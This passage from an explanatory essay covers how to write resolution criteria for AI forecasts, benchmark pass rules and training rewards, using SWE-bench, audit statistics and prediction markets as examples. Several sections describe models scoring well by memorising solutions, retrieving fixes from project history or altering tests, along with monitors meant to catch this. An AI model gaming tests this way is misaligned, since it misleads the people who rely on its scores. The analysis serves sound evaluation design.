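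The researchers compare their 3.9% with Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8%. The difference is probably real, since a true rate of 8% would produce three or fewer cases in a sample of 100 only about 4% of the time. But it doesn't show that machines write better questions, because FutureSearch kept only questions that looked easy to resolve within three months. Metaculus also hosts questions that run for decades, whose sources have much more time to disappear.

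Outside forecasters also rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but it is almost certainly 112, which fits both the total and the percentage.

A resolver should also be compared with a program that always answers no, which would have been right on about 71% of these questions. The system was right on about 95%, but it based some of its no answers on little more than an absence of news. For example, one question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents wrongly answered no because they found no reports of such additions and didn't search the list itself.

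### What a sample can show

Even a perfect sample leaves room for errors. If 3% of all cases are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain no faults about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 3%. The exact limit for n cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n:

| Cases checked, no faults found | Highest rate still plausible |
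|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on the use. It would mean about 45 bad questions in FutureSearch's set and about 500 wrong rewards in the training run by Afifi and colleagues, which included 16,896 attempts.

The table's figures hold only if the sample is random and the person checking it makes no mistakes. They also apply only to the kind of case sampled. A clean sample can't replace testing by an adversary, because people or models who look for a loophole may quickly find one that appeared in none of 100 ordinary attempts.

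FutureSearch's expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question by hand, or about 22 hours for the sample. Checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. A developer can use the time better by checking every question on which the agents disagreed and a random sample of the rest. The 131 disputed questions would take about 28 hours, and 100 of the other 1,368 would take another 22. If this turned up 20 errors among the disputed questions and two in the sample, those two would suggest about 27 errors among all 1,368. More than half of the estimated 47 errors would then be on questions where all the agents had agreed.

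Zhu and colleagues also recommend sampling when developers can't check everything, and publishing the uncertainty along with the score.

### Machine auditors and human ones

Since the checklist appeared, researchers have automated much of this kind of review. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues had five models audit the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment for each of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best model found 13 of the 24, and the five together found 20. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

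Human audits cost far more. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers. The $14.38 for the machine audit doesn't include the time people spent reading the models' 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or minor. But Tu and colleagues report that going through the 272 findings that matched no expert revision took just under an hour, so the machine audit was still cheap.

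In a larger study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics, where most tasks have a single numerical answer, and about 42% in both medicine and AI safety. People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. An author should therefore have a person check a model's findings before deleting tasks.

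Automated audits also miss issues. On Terminal-Bench 2, the same method, this time using Claude Opus 4.6 and records of past runs, found 14 of 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

People and models seem to miss different faults. In one of the bioinformatics tasks, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed, but the expert reviewers did not. Tu and colleagues suggest that the omission looked natural to an expert because whoever wrote the program had a scientific reason for it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that models are worse at spotting tests that check too little. The engineers agreed with 74% of the fault categories that the agents had flagged. This figure may overstate how far the two would agree independently, because the engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming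 a first opinion.

Using several models helps less than it might, because they miss some of the same issues. The five models in the bioinformatics audit each found between 33% and 54% of the experts' issues. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one of the 24 issues, but they all missed the same four. FutureSearch's three resolvers had a similar problem, since they were copies of one model and none of them annulled anything.

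An auditor model is most likely to miss an ambiguity in the criteria when it is the same model as the system under test, or a closely related one. If a sentence has two meanings and the model recognizes only one, it will answer the question using that meaning and, as auditor, report that the wording is clear. A model that writes forecast questions can likewise repeat its mistakes when it checks them. Using an auditor from a different developer reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because models from different developers are trained on much of the same text.

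Human reviewers should therefore check some cases that no machine has flagged. OpenAI's engineers never saw the 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the automatic filter had passed. By checking a random 100 of them, the engineers could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter had missed. Even if they had found none in that sample, the filter could still have missed about 13 among the 445.

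## A forecast about AI settled by a benchmark, worked through

Suppose someone had written this forecast question in January 2026: "Will an AI system score 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2026?" The best published score was about 81%, so the outcome looked suitably uncertain. The question also links all three kinds of criteria. Developers reward models for passing tests much like the benchmark's, the benchmark scores models on the tests they pass, and that score settles the forecast.

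### What a score of 90% would mean

A score of 90% requires 450 passes, and at least 32 of them must be on the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty. Under the draft, the forecast would therefore wrongly resolve to no for an excellent AI programmer that has never seen these projects, and could wrongly resolve to yes for a weaker one that remembers them.

OpenAI published the audit in late February, too late for an author writing in January to use. But the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. If 10% had errors, a system with no memory of the solutions could score at most about 90%, which is the draft's threshold.

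A system could also reach the threshold while solving very few difficult tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of results from Vals AI, another independent tester, sorts the tasks by how long they take. It lists 455 as taking under an hour, so a system could score 91% without solving any longer ones.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft doesn't specify who runs the test, which tools the model can use or how many attempts it gets, and each of these can change a score by several points.

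**Tools.** A model works through a harness, a program that lets it read files and run commands. Vals AI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that offers only a command line, and at 85.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. If the threshold had been 87%, whether Opus 4.8 reached it would have depended on the harness.

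**Tester.** Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Vals AI measured 78.2%. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. SWE-bench's official leaderboard ranks simple agents alongside systems that make several attempts and review them. A separate list compares models that were all run in mini-SWE-agent, but a list can omit a strong candidate. OpenAI's best coding model was missing from the February results when the programmer Simon Willison looked at them.

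**Number of tasks.** Some testers drop tasks that don't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A system that solves 430 of 477 tasks scores 90.1%, but it would score 86% (430 of 500) if the 23 dropped tasks counted as failures.

**Attempts.** Suppose a system has an independent 88% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks. It would score at least 90% in about one in ten full runs. If its developer makes ten runs and publishes the best, the published score has about a 63% chance of reaching 90%.

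### How the draft would have resolved

The answer would have been yes, probably in April. That month Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. Only selected partners could use that model, so someone could have objected that it didn't count. That objection would not have applied to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced for general use in June. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's own score for Fable 5 as 95.0%, and Vals AI got the same figure.

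The comparison in R&D World has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February. A rule that relied on developers' announcements would have had no new scores from one of the leading developers after the question's first month. Vals AI kept testing OpenAI's models until September, when ten models scored above 90% and Claude Opus 5 led with 97%. It has since archived the benchmark because the top scores had bunched together.

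So the missing details affected when the question resolved yes, but not the answer. The faulty tasks are a more serious problem. Opus 5's 97% means it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. It may have memorized the solutions, guessed what the original programmers would do, or found the fix in the project's version history. Epoch AI deletes the later history before each run, while Vals AI's published method doesn't mention doing so. The engineers may also have overestimated how hard some tasks were to pass fairly. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

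A study by the coding company Cursor suggests that looking up answers can substantially raise a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), 63% of one model's successes came from retrieving the fix, and its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access.

Newer benchmarks show that a yes resolution would have revealed little about programming ability in general. Ehrenberg (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had the top score on Real-SWE, which tests models on companies' private code, with 38.8% (Specific Labs, *Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). These tasks differ from SWE-bench's in more than secrecy, so memorization can't explain the whole gap in scores.

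### The forecast, line by line

If an honest system may be unable to reach the threshold, the author has to change the proxy, because better wording won't solve the problem. Programmers fix new bugs every week, and a model can't have memorized a fix written after its release. The question could become: "Will an AI model on sale by 30 September 2026 fix at least 90% of newly reported bugs in a test that December?"

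| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended question | Can an AI model that anyone can buy fix ordinary software bugs without having seen the fix? |
| Proxy | The model fixes at least 90%, without rounding, of 300 bugs in public Python projects. People reported and fixed all of these bugs in October and November 2026. Three engineers have checked that each report covers everything its tests require. |
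| Tester | A laboratory that the author names and pays before the question opens. Each of ten named developers chooses one model, or the laboratory chooses for it. The laboratory uses the version on sale on 30 September, in mini-SWE-agent, with no internet access or later project history. The score is the average of three runs. |
| Version | The laboratory fixes the task list on 1 December and publishes it with the results. If two of the three engineers agree within two weeks that a task is faulty, it drops out. Later corrections do not count. |
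| Fallback | If there are no results by 15 January 2027, a second named laboratory runs the same tasks by 31 March. If it does not, the author annuls the question. |
| Borderline cases | A model open only to selected partners does not count. A model that was withdrawn counts if it is on sale again by 30 September. A model may try several repairs but must submit one, and may spend at most $10 per task. |
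| Resolver | Someone who holds no position in the question and works for no AI developer. They apply the laboratory's figure and decide only whether a model was on sale. |

The fallback uses the same tasks with a different tester. Falling back on another benchmark would change the question, even if experts recommended that benchmark at the time. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. The threshold wouldn't have carried over either, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified and 77.8% on Pro, which would have resolved the question yes on Verified and no on Pro.

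The withdrawal clause covers what happened to Fable 5, which went off sale three days after its announcement because of American export controls and returned on 1 July.

Running the test would be affordable. Opus 5 cost Vals AI $1.29 per task, so three runs over 300 tasks would cost about $1,160. Paying engineers to check the tasks would cost far more.

This version still has weaknesses. A trader could report a batch of easy bugs in October to raise the scores, so the laboratory should keep its choice of projects secret until it publishes the results. The 90% threshold is also left over from the draft. The author could test current models on bugs from December 2025 and then ask about two or three thresholds near the likely result. Nobody ran this test, so its result is unknown.

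### The same intention as a pass rule

The author of a new benchmark wants to learn the same thing but needs a verdict on each task instead of one answer at the end of the year. The pass rule could read:

"A model solves a task if its change fixes the reported bug and passes every hidden test. It may use any method except looking up the original fix or altering the tests. The score is the average over three attempts. If a test rejects a correct change or accepts a wrong one, the maintainers repair or remove it, regrade all saved attempts and publish a new version."

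The 90% threshold is no longer needed, because readers can compare scores without one. The model no longer has to be on sale, as long as the results identify which model was tested. The two-week limit on corrections is also unnecessary, because nobody has money at stake.

The clause on attempts needs more care here than in the forecast, because people will use the scores for different purposes. Ehrenberg describes running three trials and reporting both pass@3, the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and pass^3, the share it solves every time. If a model has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@3 is 99.2% and its pass^3 is 51.2%. Pass@3 will matter more to someone who can check the results and discard failures, and pass^3 to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

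Because new bugs eventually become old ones, the maintainers can keep adding tasks or use private code, as Specific Labs did. But private code is expensive to license, and Specific Labs' benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single faulty task could shift a score by up to ten points. For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter the material out of training data.

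Rewriting a benchmark's questions can show whether memorisation affects scores. Anthropic rewrote 100 questions about scientific charts, and three leading models scored higher on the rewritten versions than on the originals. It concluded that memorisation had little effect on that benchmark. An author could do the same with bugs by changing the names and details in the code, but would have to check that the new version is about as hard as the original.

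### The same intention as a training reward

A developer who wants to train this ability could write:

"An attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. The tests run where the model cannot reach them. An attempt earns −1 if a monitor finds that the model looked up the fix or tried to change the tests. No task comes from a benchmark on which the developer reports results, or from the projects in such a benchmark."

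| Clause | Forecast | Benchmark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | 90% of tasks | Each task separately | Each attempt separately |
| Deadline | Fixed before anyone bets | None, but each version has a date | None |
| A test proves faulty | Two weeks to remove it | Regrade and publish a new version | Stop using it at once, and check what the model has learned |
| Who decides | An outside resolver | Tests, with reviewers for doubtful passes | Tests and a monitor |

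The reward has to work without a person reading each attempt, so the ban on looking up the fix needs a monitor and, better still, an environment where the fix isn't available. The last sentence, which has no equivalent in the other two versions, keeps the developer from training the model on the questions that other people use to measure it.

A strict test also does more harm here. In a task like Pylint's, only attempts that happen to use the undisclosed function name earn a reward, so training makes the model better at recalling or guessing what the original programmers wrote. This ability would also raise its score on SWE-bench Verified, where many faulty tests require such details. The January draft would then resolve yes partly because the training reward had the same fault as the benchmark.

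### Markets on the best model

Kalshi has nine contracts, each for a different company, on whose model will lead the "Coding Average" column of LiveBench, a public benchmark, at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that later revisions to the leaderboard don't count and that all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract is in the lead.

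Specifying the column and the hour leaves little room for dispute, but a mistaken entry at 10 a.m. would settle the market permanently, as the false edit to the Myrnohrad map did. LiveBench also regularly rewrites its questions to stop models from memorising them, so a model that leads in August may lose its lead by December even if no competitor releases anything.

The clause on unlisted companies matters because one of them could win. In August, the American company Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place. Its model was a modified version of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and scored 82.47 against the original's 81.45. A company can therefore overtake a model's creator by modifying the creator's own model. A panel of eight forecasters gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance of winning. If that is right, the nine Yes contracts together are worth about 90 cents.

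The panel gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, but traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model led by two points. The traders may have known more about upcoming releases, or they may have overestimated how well a lead in August predicts one in December.

Polymarket asks more generally which company has the best AI model at the end of each month. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that on 13 October its traders gave Google a 70% chance, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. In August, OpenAI had held four of the top six places on LiveBench's coding list. The two rankings have different dates and also use different meanings of "best", which readers can't tell from a headline that doesn't name the leaderboard.

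In 2025, Polymarket used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, to settle these monthly markets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 10 points above the average. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

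Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a developer can use to train a model to win its votes. None of this requires false votes or a false entry on the leaderboard. A market's author can limit the effect by counting only the version that the public can use:

"A model counts only if the version on the leaderboard is the version on sale. The winner is the company whose model has the highest average score over the last seven days of the month."

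The average would deal with a brief lead or a temporary error, but it wouldn't stop a developer from privately testing 27 versions and then selling the one with the luckiest score. Only the leaderboard's operators can prevent that.

### A contested question about general AI

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The question requires a single system that can do four things:

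- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

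Forecasters have disagreed about whether to follow these conditions literally. Some argue that modern language models are plainly general in the sense the author meant, so the question is likely to resolve no when it should resolve yes. Others reply that the conditions are public and that people have forecast on them for years. The question was still open in 2025.

The exam clause was presumably meant to exclude a system that had merely practised for the SAT. But developers now train models on so much of the web that a model has almost certainly seen more than ten of these exams, and the clause would then exclude it however good it is at mathematics. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and few laboratories have a reason to spend time on an old video game. As with the Angry Birds question, the date on which this one resolves yes may therefore depend on when someone chooses to run the tests.

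The question's author and two experts he chooses also decide disputed cases. Metaculus now advises against this and reserves such decisions for its own staff. It also strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, so it would be better to add a new question alongside the old one. The new question's exam clause could use the same idea as the test on fresh bugs: "The system takes an exam that nobody had written when its developer released it."
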